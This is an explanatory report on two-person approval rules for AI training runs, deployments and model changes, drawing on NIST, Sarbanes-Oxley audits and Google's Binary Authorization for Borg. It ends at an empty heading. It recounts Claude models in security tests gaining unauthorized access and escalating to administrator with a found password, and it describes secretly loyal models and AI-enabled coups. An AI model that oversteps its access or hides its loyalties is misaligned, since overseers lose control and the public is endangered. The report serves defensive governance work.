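# Multi-party approval for large compute jobs and production changes at AI labs

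## The people, jobs and changes that an approval rule governs

Multi-party approval is a rule that an action takes effect only after at least one person other than the requester has approved it. The two-person version is called "dual authorization" or "the two-person rule", and the usual example is a vault that opens only when two people turn two keys. An AI lab can require this approval before anyone starts a large compute job or changes a model that the public is using.

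A language model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the computing job that sets those weights. The software repeatedly feeds the model text or tasks, measures the errors and adjusts the weights, and the largest runs take weeks or months. Fine-tuning is a shorter training run that starts from existing weights. An inference run uses finished weights to produce answers, without changing the weights. Inference can take as much hardware as training because a lab can run many copies of the same model at once.

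These jobs run on clusters, which are groups of linked machines full of AI chips. A cluster scheduler decides when and on which machines each job runs. Each team has a quota, which is its share of the cluster. Engineers measure a job in accelerator-hours or in FLOP. An accelerator-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so 1,000 chips in use for a day make 24,000 accelerator-hours. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations the job performs. Deployment means making a model available to users. A deployed model usually has a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that the model receives before any user's message.

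### One model, from job submission to public release

Suppose a researcher at a lab with no approval rule wants to train a new model. One person could act alone at each of the following steps.

1. The researcher writes a configuration file that names the code, the data, the starting weights and the number of chips, and submits it. The scheduler tests whether the account has permission and whether the team has quota left. If both hold, the job starts, and nobody else has looked at what it will train. An admission check, a test that a job must pass before the scheduler lets it start, is the natural place to require a second person.
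2. The job turns out to be too big for the team's quota. An administrator raises the quota, or takes capacity from another team, with one command.
3. Halfway through, the run crashes. Whoever restarts it can change the data or the settings, and the job keeps its old name.
4. The run ends and writes its weights to storage. Anyone with access to that storage can copy them, or start a fine-tuning job from them that is tiny beside the original run.
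5. Staff begin to use the model inside the company. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define this internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. One person with the right permissions could open the model to a new group, switch off its safeguards for them, or set a very large number of copies to work on a private project.
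6. An engineer points the public service at the new weights and sets the system prompt and the safety filters. Each of these is a production change, meaning a change that can alter what a deployed model does for its users, or who may use it and how. Some are a few lines of text, like the unauthorised edits to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. Google, by contrast, has software that checks for review at the moment of deployment.

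Concentrating the rule on the last step, release, would be a mistake because some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that the company does not plan to release and that appears to be more powerful than its best released model. Stix and colleagues expect more systems of this kind and point out that outsiders know very little about how labs run them.

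### The definitions in NIST SP 800-53

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes dual authorization in its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Under control AC-3(2), two authorized people must approve "privileged commands and/or other organization-defined actions" before they can execute. The stated purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders. Each organisation decides which actions need two approvals, and making that decision is most of the difficulty for an AI lab.

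A second entry, CM-5(4), covers changes to systems. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, it requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement any change to the components the organisation has selected. It is stricter than AC-3(2) because both people must have the skill to judge whether the proposed change correctly implements the approved one, and they are accountable for it afterwards. For example, a manager who approves a training configuration she cannot read would satisfy AC-3(2) but not CM-5(4).

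Both entries suggest rotating the duty among people so that a requester and an approver are less likely to collude. AC-3(2) also advises organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when safety requires an immediate response, and AC-3(10) provides for an audited override of access controls. The emergency override, a recorded procedure for acting without prior approval when waiting would do more harm, derives from these provisions. NIST (2025) issued the latest release of the catalogue in August 2025. It focused on software updates and patches and did not change the two dual-authorization entries.

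Separation of duties, which people often confuse with approval, means dividing a task so that nobody holds all the permissions needed to complete it alone. For example, the people who can write training code cannot also release weights to the public. Separation governs standing permissions, while approval governs a single action, such as running a particular job today. A lab needs both, since an approval rule gives little protection if the requester can also edit the list of approvers.

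### Four cases the rule should meet

The same second approval has to guard against a malicious employee, an outsider using an employee's account, an employee's mistake, and an AI agent doing something nobody asked for. It works for a different reason in each case.

Someone who steals an account gets all of its owner's permissions and looks identical to the owner in the logs. If requests need a second approver, the thief must also control another identity or get the request past a colleague who may ask the owner about it. Something close to this happened at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential with which a program identifies itself to a service, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. This access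 remained possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. An approval rule for large jobs would not have prevented this, because the contractors sent requests to models that were already running. Anthropic would have had to require approval for issuing credentials and ensure that the system could not produce one any other way.

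Honest mistakes are probably the most common of the four, and the same Anthropic risk report, from August 2026, describes a large one. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), an article on a French technology site, reports that on the platforms where contractors rate model answers, a technical flag meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of exchanges about biological weapons and the logging of the alerts. This lasted eleven months and affected about 133 million exchanges from a pool of some 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later had a model re-read all of them, and it flagged 1,197. Most of these came from the company's own staff or from deliberate testing, and a manual review of the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning malicious use. The harm therefore appears to have been small, but Anthropic concluded that similar undiscovered problems have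 become more likely.

A second approver would have caught the flag only if they knew that it also turned off the logging. Approval helps against mistakes to the extent that the approver can see the consequences of a change, which is the competence that CM-5(4) requires. Mistakes also happen in compute jobs. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, lists an entry from the same document on directly training on misaligned behaviour during a production training run.

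AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, usually work under a person's or a service's credentials, so they may appear in a scheduler as ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration at an outside partner left the models connected to the internet. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026) adds details from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The models' instructions described the test environment as cut off from the internet. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours per session, and one of them used a password it had found to become an administrator and change system settings. Anthropic found no evidence that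 the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The lab had authorised the tests, so an approver who looked only at the size and purpose of the job would have agreed to them and missed the network connection that made them dangerous.

Agents' speed makes them harder to govern. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, compares an agent that has drifted from its user's intent to an insider attack, and cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. That delay is a reason to stop an agent's action beforehand rather than rely on noticing it later.

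People invented the approval rule to guard against malicious insiders, who already have legitimate permissions, understand the systems and know what a normal request looks like. Under the rule, an insider has to recruit or deceive a colleague. This may not work if the insider runs the company.

### Forethought's three risk factors

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the fullest account of what a malicious insider at an AI lab might want in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). The report argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, and that the leaders of AI projects are among the most likely to try. It identifies three risk factors, all of which assume AI far more capable than existed at the time of publication. The two that concern the loyalties of AI systems also assume that governments or armies have deployed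 such advanced AI.

Exclusive access means that a few people have AI capabilities, such as weapons design or hacking, that nobody else can match. This factor is the most clearly connected to large jobs. One conversation with an unrestricted model gives a person some advantage, but the report's scenario involves millions of copies working for one leader, which takes an enormous inference run. Forethought notes that senior figures have significant influence over how a project allocates its compute and could direct more of it to their own work, so an approval rule has to cover transfers of compute quota as well as jobs. Giving one more person access to an unrestricted model requires no large job, and a lab that counts only changes to public products will miss it.

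A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while working for somebody else. Giving a model such a loyalty takes a training job, and putting that model into an army or a ministry takes a release, so an approval rule can apply at both steps. The training job may be small, however. The report warns that any fine-tuning process could produce a model that acts against its official specification, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time. A threshold measured only in FLOP would exempt a small job. The approver at release would need the record of which jobs produced the model, because the loyalty is assumed to be very hard to detect in the finished model.

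Singular loyalty is the factor that approval rules do least to prevent. An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its leaders, and so loses the people who might have refused an order. This requires a deployment and usually some training, but nobody has to hide either. In one of the report's illustrations, a lab builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers ask for ethical constraints beyond obeying the law, but management replies that these would hurt productivity, and prevails. Under a two-person rule, two people would have signed off on that decision, quite possibly both from management.

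The report's remedies include multi-party permissions for models without guardrails, separation of duties between the teams that control different stages of development, and review by several people of all code used to build a model. These measures are meant to hold against even the most senior executives. The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but argues that removing a well-established protection is difficult and visible, and that many people would seize power only if the opportunity came easily. This argument about motives is plausible but has no data behind it. A two-person rule is best suited to stopping such opportunists.

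### What Anthropic has said about its own controls

Anthropic called for such a rule early, in its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*. It said that two-party control was necessary to secure advanced AI and should apply to all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It described a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical production systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, for a limited time, and gives a business reason. Anthropic's statements don't show what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI do or have published on this point.

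Under that design, the coworker approves the employee's access for an agreed period, but nothing in the description requires a second person to look at the job that the employee then launches. This may be enough to protect weights from theft, since access is most of what a thief wants. But it leaves a gap in controlling what a lab trains and runs, because the people who launch jobs need access every day and will always have a good reason for it.

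The 2023 post said only that Anthropic "is implementing" two-party controls, and gave no date or list of systems already covered. Later documents describe more controls as being in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists its blocking interventions, which stop an action instead of recording it, under four headings: model weight security, sandboxing in training and evaluations, reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to code), and sandboxing and blocking classifiers in internal deployments. None of the headings mentions launching compute jobs. The report also has a section on a review before internal deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a review of this sort, a 24-hour alignment check that Anthropic introduced before giving a model wider internal use as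 an agent. It adds that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. Such a review is a production control, but it is brief and examines the model rather than the person who wants to deploy it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thezvi interprets Anthropic's revised safety policy as requiring the company to have security against insider threats, and as recommending that the industry extend this to cover everyone up to and including the chief executive. Not all of Anthropic's risk analyses cover insider threats. In its analysis for the model Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic considers only harm that comes largely from the model's own actions and expressly excludes threat models that depend on intentional harm by humans.

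Outsiders have so far had few ways to check any of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August document for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication, although it redacted nothing. This let them test the report's reasoning but not confirm that a particular control was switched on, and the eleven-month flag shows that a lab may be wrong about this itself.

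## What Sarbanes-Oxley change controls require and what an AI lab can copy

Shareholders used to have the same problem as METR's reviewers. They could read what a company wrote about its accounts but had little way to tell whether the controls behind the figures worked. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which holds executives responsible for those controls and requires most large listed companies to have an outside auditor test them. Part of this testing covers software changes, and a lab could use much of the same routine to check that a second person approved a job or a release.

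### Sections 302 and 404

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They are also responsible for the company's internal controls, which they must have evaluated within the 90 days before the report. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in those controls and about any fraud, however small, that involves management or employees with a significant role in the controls.

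Section 404(a) requires management to publish a yearly assessment of the company's "internal control over financial reporting". The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes this as the controls that give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable and follow accounting rules. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment. The U.S. Code exempts smaller companies and young "emerging growth companies" from 404(b), but not from 404(a).

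The Act does not prescribe two approvers for a software change. Nor does PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that auditors follow when they test these controls. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is the body that the Act created to oversee auditors.)

Sarbanes-Oxley audits extend to software because a program calculates the company's revenue figure. An auditor who tested that program in May needs some reason to believe that it still works the same way in December. IT general controls, which cover access, changes and operations in the computer systems that financial reports depend on, provide that reason. The company chooses how to implement them, and AS 2201 accepts that a small company may have too few people to divide duties and may use alternative controls. Larger companies commonly bar developers from releasing their own changes. Once a company relies on that rule,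 the auditor tests whether staff follow it. So when an engineer is told that "SOX requires a second reviewer", the requirement is the employer's own rule.

### One change to a billing program

Suppose a lab charges customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. An engineer notices that the billing program counts some tokens twice when a request fails and the software retries it. An auditor would expect the fix to go through change management, a process that records each step of requesting, testing, approving and releasing a change.

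1. **Request.** The engineer opens a ticket that describes the fault, names the program and estimates the effect on invoices.
2. **Authorization.** The manager responsible for billing agrees that the work should go ahead. No code exists yet, so the manager is agreeing only to the purpose.
3. **Test.** The engineer writes the correction on a separate copy of the system. Someone in finance compares the new invoices with a few worked out by hand and attaches the results to the ticket.
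4. **Approval.** A second engineer reads the finished code and the test results and agrees to its release. The approval has to identify the exact version, since otherwise it would not cover a line that the developer added afterwards.
5. **Release.** Somebody other than the developer puts the new version into service. A program can do this instead if the developer cannot alter it, and Google has automated its Sarbanes-Oxley checks along these lines.

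Each step leaves a record of who took it and when. The order also matters, because an approval dated after the release is only a review of a change that is already live.

### How an auditor tests 400 changes

The auditor begins with the design of the control. AS 2201 recommends a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a single transaction from its origin through the company's systems and questions the staff at each important point. For a change control, the auditor would follow one change from ticket to running code and ask who could have released it without approval.

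The auditor next tests whether people follow the procedure. Suppose the billing systems went through 400 changes during the year. The auditor needs the full list before choosing which changes to test. It's better to take that list from the log of the software that puts code into service than from the ticket system, because a change that bypassed the procedure may have no ticket. To establish that the list is complete, the auditor watches an employee extract it, checks the filters and the count, and then checks that it includes the latest versions of several programs now in service. This is the step most worth copying, because a lab that audits only its approved requests will miss anything that bypassed approval.

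The auditor then draws 25 changes at random and inspects the ticket, test results, approval and release record for each. AS 2201 sets no sample size, but it requires more evidence where the risk is greater. It ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observing the control, inspecting documents, and independently performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. The auditor must also consider whether the approver had the authority and competence to approve the change, and CM-5(4) has a similar requirement.

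Suppose only one of the 25 sampled changes lacks approval. That rate, 4 percent, would suggest 16 unapproved changes among the 400, but the sample is small and the true number could be much higher. If 57 of the 400 lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would still contain at most one of them about one time in ten.

AS 2201 does not require a control to work without any deviation, so whether the control is effective depends on why the approval is missing. If an engineer repaired an outage at night under the company's emergency procedure and a colleague reviewed the work the next morning, the auditor might test more changes and conclude that the control works. But if the developer had permission to release changes alone, the control has a design fault, and testing a larger sample would not fix it. The other 24 developers may have had the same permission and asked for approval only because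 they chose to.

A more serious limitation for an AI lab is that sampling will probably miss a single malicious change. If exactly one of the 400 changes is malicious, a sample of 25 has about a 6 percent chance of including it. That is tolerable when the aim is to learn how reliably staff follow a procedure and most failures are small, but not when the aim is to find one employee who acted alone once. A lab should have software compare every job and release with its approval, and reserve sampling for what software can't assess well, such as whether the approver understood the request.

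### Deficiency, significant deficiency and material weakness

Auditors grade a failed control by the misstatements it could allow. Under AS 2201, a deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. An isolated unapproved change to a program that formats invoices is probably no more than a deficiency.

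A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve attention from the people who oversee the company's financial reporting. Suppose several developers can release billing changes on their own, but the finance department compares total invoices with total usage every month and would notice a large error. AS 2201 lets the auditor take this compensating control into account if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement.

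Without that monthly comparison, the same permissions could amount to a material weakness, which is a deficiency that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. Management can then no longer call its controls effective, and the auditor must publish an adverse opinion. Several smaller deficiencies that affect the same account can also add up to a material weakness.

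An auditor's grade for a control failure does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred, and a lab should copy this principle unchanged. The flag that switched off Anthropic's safeguards for contractors seems to have done little harm, but that is weak evidence of whether the control was sound. Under AS 2201, an auditor would look at the volume exposed and at what could have passed through unnoticed. By those tests, the failure would be hard to grade as less than a material weakness.

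### What the research shows about results and costs

The evidence that section 404 reduces misstatement is mixed. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, cites SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 on how often companies had to issue material corrections to their accounts. An average of 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies subject to auditor attestation did so each year, compared with 1.5 percent of the largest companies, 4 percent of emerging growth companies and 2.5 percent of other exempt companies. But large companies have bigger finance departments and emerging growth companies are young, so these differences may have little to do with attestation.

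GAO also examined 100 corrections from 2022 and 2023 and found that management had cited ineffective controls in 93 of them. This finding is partly circular as evidence that bad controls cause bad accounts, because AS 2201 treats a material correction as an indicator of a material weakness. A company that has just corrected its accounts therefore has good reason to conclude that its controls failed.

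An outside auditor is worth having but will miss most of the serious cases. In a 2023 study that GAO reviewed, 34 percent of companies that later had to correct their accounts had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the misstated period or the year before. The other 66 percent had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. A 2017 study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of them. These studies cover section 404 as a whole, so they cannot show how much approving software changes contributes.

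The costs are only slightly easier to measure, because auditors rarely bill for attestation separately. In GAO's sample of 98 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption, and then roughly levelled off. A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti put internal compliance costs at around $1.8 million a year for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Smaller companies spend less in total but more in proportion to their size. These sums are trivial for a leading AI lab, but they are unlikely to include the hours that finished work spends waiting for an approver, which is what researchers would notice.

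### Which labs the Act covers, and from when

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been subject to both parts of section 404 for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. OpenAI has not listed, so it has no section 404 duties.

Item 308 of the SEC's Regulation S-K lets a newly listed company omit management's assessment and the auditor's attestation from its first annual report. If SpaceX and Anthropic report by calendar year, they can omit both from their reports for 2026, due in early 2027, but must include management's assessment in their reports for 2027. The section 302 certifications start earlier, with the first quarterly or annual report.

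Under the present rules, the first attestation would appear in the same 2027 reports. Both companies are too large to be emerging growth companies, which must have annual revenue under $1.235 billion, according to GAO. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the National Law Review. By the end of 2027 both should be "large accelerated filers", the SEC's class for companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares and twelve months of reporting. These companies have 60 days to file an annual report, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*, so the attestations would be due by the end of February 2028.

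That date may change because the SEC proposed a new rule in May 2026. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* explains that a company of any size would have to report for 60 months before it could become a large accelerated filer. Companies that are not large accelerated filers would be exempt from attestation. Mondaq expects that the SEC could adopt the rule as early as the first half of 2027. Unless the final version makes an exception for companies already listed, SpaceX and Anthropic would complete 60 months of reporting in 2031 and have their first attestations in early 2032. Until then, management would still have to assess its own controls.

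Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that the proposal would make reduced disclosure and no attestation the default for about 81 percent of the companies it analysed. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* adds that those companies account for only about 6.5 percent of the market's publicly held shares, but the five-year wait would also apply to very large new companies, including the two labs.

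### What falls outside financial reporting

Even a full attestation would cover only some of the systems that matter for safety. Anthropic's S-1, its registration statement for investors, lists $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to the National Law Review. thezvi puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion of this "regardless of actual usage". An auditor will want to confirm that these amounts are right, but an amount owed regardless of usage is the same whether the chips trained an approved model or one with a secret loyalty.

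The table sorts a lab's systems by whether an error in them could plausibly misstate the accounts.

| System | Inside financial reporting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usage metering and customer billing | Yes | They produce the revenue figure |
| Contracts and payments for chips and cloud capacity | Yes | They determine costs and future obligations |
| Records of which team used which chips | Probably in part | The lab may use them to divide costs between research and serving customers |
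| Approval to start a job or raise a quota | Mostly no | It affects who uses the capacity more than what the capacity costs |
| Stored weights, and the record of the jobs that produced them | Mostly no | Research is generally booked as an expense, so altered weights change few figures |
| System prompts and safety filters | Usually no | They change what the model does, seldom what the customer owes |
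| The list of staff who may use an unrestricted internal model | No | It has no direct effect on the accounts |

AS 2201's definition of internal control over financial reporting includes preventing or promptly detecting unauthorized use of a company's assets, but only where that use could have a material effect on the financial statements. A rogue training run is unauthorized use, but it could be too small to be material. For example, a fine-tuning job of 24,000 accelerator-hours would cost $72,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. That is about four millionths of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.8 billion by thezvi's account. An auditor could properly ignore the job even if it had removed every safeguard from the company's best model.

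A lab therefore needs its own equivalent of materiality. It could adapt the PCAOB's definition and call a control materially weak if there is a reasonable possibility that one person's unapproved job or change could cause serious harm before anybody detects it. Serious harm is hard to define. Accountants can add up errors in dollars and correct last year's figures, but a lab has no common unit for comparing system prompt mistakes with a stolen model, and it cannot recall weights that somebody has copied. A lab would do better to list the outcomes that count as material, such as an unrestricted model reaching people outside an approved group, or a release whose training history nobody can reconstruct. It does not have to estimate the probability of each. AS 2201 requires only a judgement that something is reasonably possible, and refers to the assurance that "prudent officials" would want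 in their own affairs.

AS 2201's treatment of automated controls needs less adaptation. If a program applies a rule automatically, the auditor may rely on an earlier test of it, as long as the program has not changed and the controls over changes, access and operations still work. The standard adds that such a program may depend on other data, such as the table of rates used in an interest calculation. A cluster's admission check likewise depends on its list of approvers and its approval threshold (the size or kind of job that requires a second person), so testing the software alone would not be enough.

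### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed an agreement that would apply part of this structure to safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*), so OpenAI has accepted outside review of its safety controls although it is not a listed company.

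Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings. Listed companies have close counterparts to all four for their accounts: financial controls, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee.

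The accord lacks most of what makes the financial version enforceable. It is one page long and creates no legal duty. Business Standard notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Without an equivalent of AS 2201, one evaluator might test a complete list of changes while another interviews a few managers, and both could report that the controls work. No body inspects the evaluators as the PCAOB inspects auditors. The board committee's independence may also be questionable at some companies. At Anthropic, thezvi reports, a single share held for the founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, and AS 2201 warns that collusion or improper management override can defeat a control.

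The risks that the accord mentions also differ from those an approval rule addresses. They include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unintentionally. A lab could comply with the accord and still let one employee start a large training run alone. The companies are free to go further, and one convenient way is to include their approval rules among the controls that the outside auditor examines. A lab could give the auditor the scheduler's own record of every job, so that the test starts from all jobs rather than only the approved requests.

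## Mandatory code review and checks at deployment

An auditor may discover a missing approval months after the job has finished. Software companies use earlier checks, starting with code review, in which a second engineer reads a change before it enters the company's shared code.

### Review that nobody can skip

In *Deploying Code*, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues treat code review as a form of "multi-party authorization", Google's name for multi-party approval. The chapter appears in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues at Google. Spradlin and colleagues argue that review must be mandatory, so that nobody can submit a change alone. If review is only a custom, a second person will still read most changes that contain honest mistakes, but a malicious employee or someone using a stolen account will not ask for a review.

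A contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency platform, added a change that redirected funds to themselves. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, cites this case and notes that a two-person review could have caught the change.

Review is mandatory only if the system that stores the code refuses any change that lacks a second person's approval. The reviewer also has to understand the change or question the author about it, since otherwise every change can be approved with very little review.

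### Why reviewed code may not be the code that runs

Reviewers read source code, but machines run a program that a build system produces from that code, with settings supplied at launch. An engineer may build the program from a laptop copy that contains unreviewed edits, or launch it with a debugging feature intended only for tests. At the software company SolarWinds, attackers compromised the build system and inserted malicious code during each build, so even a perfect review of the source code would not have detected it.

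Spradlin and colleagues conclude that a company should check both what is deployed and who deploys it, because an authorized person may still be mistaken or malicious. A cluster scheduler that checks only an account's permissions and quota does not check what the job will run.

### Binary Authorization for Borg, step by step

Google checks both with a system called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg, the cluster software behind Google's services, starts more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs. In a description last updated in May 2024, Google says BAB limits what one employee can do alone, whether that person is malicious, has lost control of an account or received access by accident.

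Suppose an engineer wants to change the program that sorts users' photos.

1. **Review.** At least one engineer other than the author approves the change, and the owners of the photo program must agree to it. Google often cannot apply the same review to open-source code that it imports.
2. **Build.** A central system, which employees cannot reach into, turns the code into a program. It also produces provenance, a signed record of the source, configuration and build process behind a piece of running software. The record includes a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint calculated from the program's contents, so any later alteration shows.
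3. **Policy.** The program runs under a service identity, an account that belongs to the photo service instead of to a person. The service's owners write a policy that defines which code and settings may run under that identity. By default, both must come from the central repository, which generally means that somebody has reviewed them. A change to the policy needs review too.
4. **Check before credentials.** When somebody asks Borg to start the new version, Borg first consults BAB. If the job meets the policy, Borg issues the certificate with which the job proves its identity to other services. This check applies even to people who have permission to deploy.
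5. **Daily re-verification.** At least once a day, BAB compares the jobs that have started with the current policies and notifies the owners of any that do not comply.
6. **Emergency override.** During an outage, a developer can bypass the check in step 4 by setting a flag and giving a reason. BAB logs the reason with a snapshot of the code, and alerts both the service's owners and Google's central security team.

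The fourth step is the most useful for an AI lab. In its original announcement of BAB, Google described a move from trusting an identity, and therefore everybody who can operate it, to trusting a specific piece of reviewed code. A lab could protect the weights of its best model this way, so that an engineer who can start jobs could not read the weights with a program that nobody else had reviewed.

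The last two steps detect problems but do not prevent them. In Google's description, a developer who uses the override must justify it but does not have to wait for a colleague. That is reasonable when a service is down and the action is reversible, but less so for a job that can copy weights, because the copying may finish before anybody reads the alert. *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the Google book, suggests that a second person's approval can serve as the emergency procedure. That person approves the use of a powerful role, which takes much less time than reviewing code.

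Google does not apply the full check to every service. Services without sensitive data, and in rare cases services with an approved exception, may have a policy that only requires traceable code or one that turns BAB off. Google is mainly concerned with user data. An AI lab would have to count model weights as sensitive too, which would bring much of its research under the strict policy.

Lees and Chuvakin report that Google first used BAB to log violations without blocking them, and that the operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually turns on blocking for new projects after a brief trial. Lees and Chuvakin also recommend policies that cover a whole part of the organisation, so that the rule applies to a new project from its first day. A lab that adds teams and clusters every few months needs such policies even more.

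### Provenance for a set of weights

Spradlin and colleagues define a build as any transformation of input artifacts into output artifacts, where an artifact can be any piece of data. Training fits this definition because it turns code, settings, data and perhaps earlier weights into new weights. A lab could therefore produce signed provenance for every training run and refuse to deploy weights that lack it.

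To check the record, the software verifies the signature, confirms that the hash matches the weights being deployed, and tests the recorded facts against the policy. For example, the policy might require that the run started from an approved model and used only listed datasets.

The cluster's own software must write the record of a training run, because a training script that wrote its own record could report something other than what it ran. This applies the design that Spradlin and colleagues recommend, in which a trusted program starts the build and signs the provenance, while user-supplied commands run in a separate environment without access to the signing key. A training script is also a user-supplied command, and it may run for weeks. The record must also include any settings the researcher entered at launch, as these can change the model as much as the code does.

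Provenance doesn't establish that a dataset is harmless, but it tells an approver which dataset to examine.

### The SLSA source track

Google put the key concepts of BAB into SLSA, a framework that other organisations can adopt. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added a "source track" covering how people write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025).

SLSA's *Source* defines four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system, which stores each revision of the code. Level 2 adds a permanent history and evidence of who changed what. Level 3 requires the system to enforce whatever technical rules the organisation has chosen. Only Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, which is a line of development covered by the organisation's rules. A lab could therefore meet Level 3 while letting one person change its training code alone.

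Level 4 contains details that a lab should copy into approvals for jobs as well as code:

- The approval covers only the final revision, as with the billing fix.
- An approval applies in one context. Code that two people approved for an experiment needs another review before it enters the release branch.
- The reviewer must see a clear representation of the result. A list of altered bytes in an image file would not do, and neither would the bare name of a new dataset.

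The rule must also cover other threats that SLSA lists: one person may control two accounts, an administrator may be able to switch the requirement off, and an exemption for a supposedly harmless type of file may let a harmful one through. SLSA also requires controls to be continuous, so if one lapses, an organisation can claim it again only from a new revision onward. On a cluster, this would mean treating every job that started while the approval check was down as unapproved until somebody had examined it.

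The specification is less consistent about automated contributors. *Source* lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review if no one person can influence its identity or code. The list of threats recommends two-person review even for changes that robots write. A lab should prefer the stricter version, particularly for AI agents, because an engineer who instructs an agent alone can influence what it does.

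SLSA does not claim to address two colleagues who collude, a harmful change that looks benign, or a reviewer who approves without reading. It suggests using more reviewers, or more senior ones, to counter collusion, but warns of diminishing returns.

### When the second person cannot really refuse

Barrett and colleagues expect multi-party authorization to prevent mistakes, discourage malicious insiders, and force an outside attacker to compromise a second person or get a disguised change past one. But they warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing beside the desk. They recommend letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards and having someone independent audit some or all approvals of a given type. They consider the system of little value if the technology or the social setting makes refusal impossible.

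How much an approval covers also matters. Companies often ask a second person to approve membership of a group or the use of a powerful role, which leaves the approver with little idea what the requester will do with it. Anthropic's 2023 design for temporary access uses this broad kind of approval. Barrett and colleagues prefer approval of one narrow, well-defined action where possible.

Their third concern is stolen credentials. If all employees use the same type of centrally managed computer, an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several, including the approver's. Google therefore makes the requester also confirm very risky actions on a secured phone. Phone confirmation alone doesn't stop an insider, who can confirm his own request, so Barrett and colleagues combine it with approval by a second person.

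### Google's exception for machine learning

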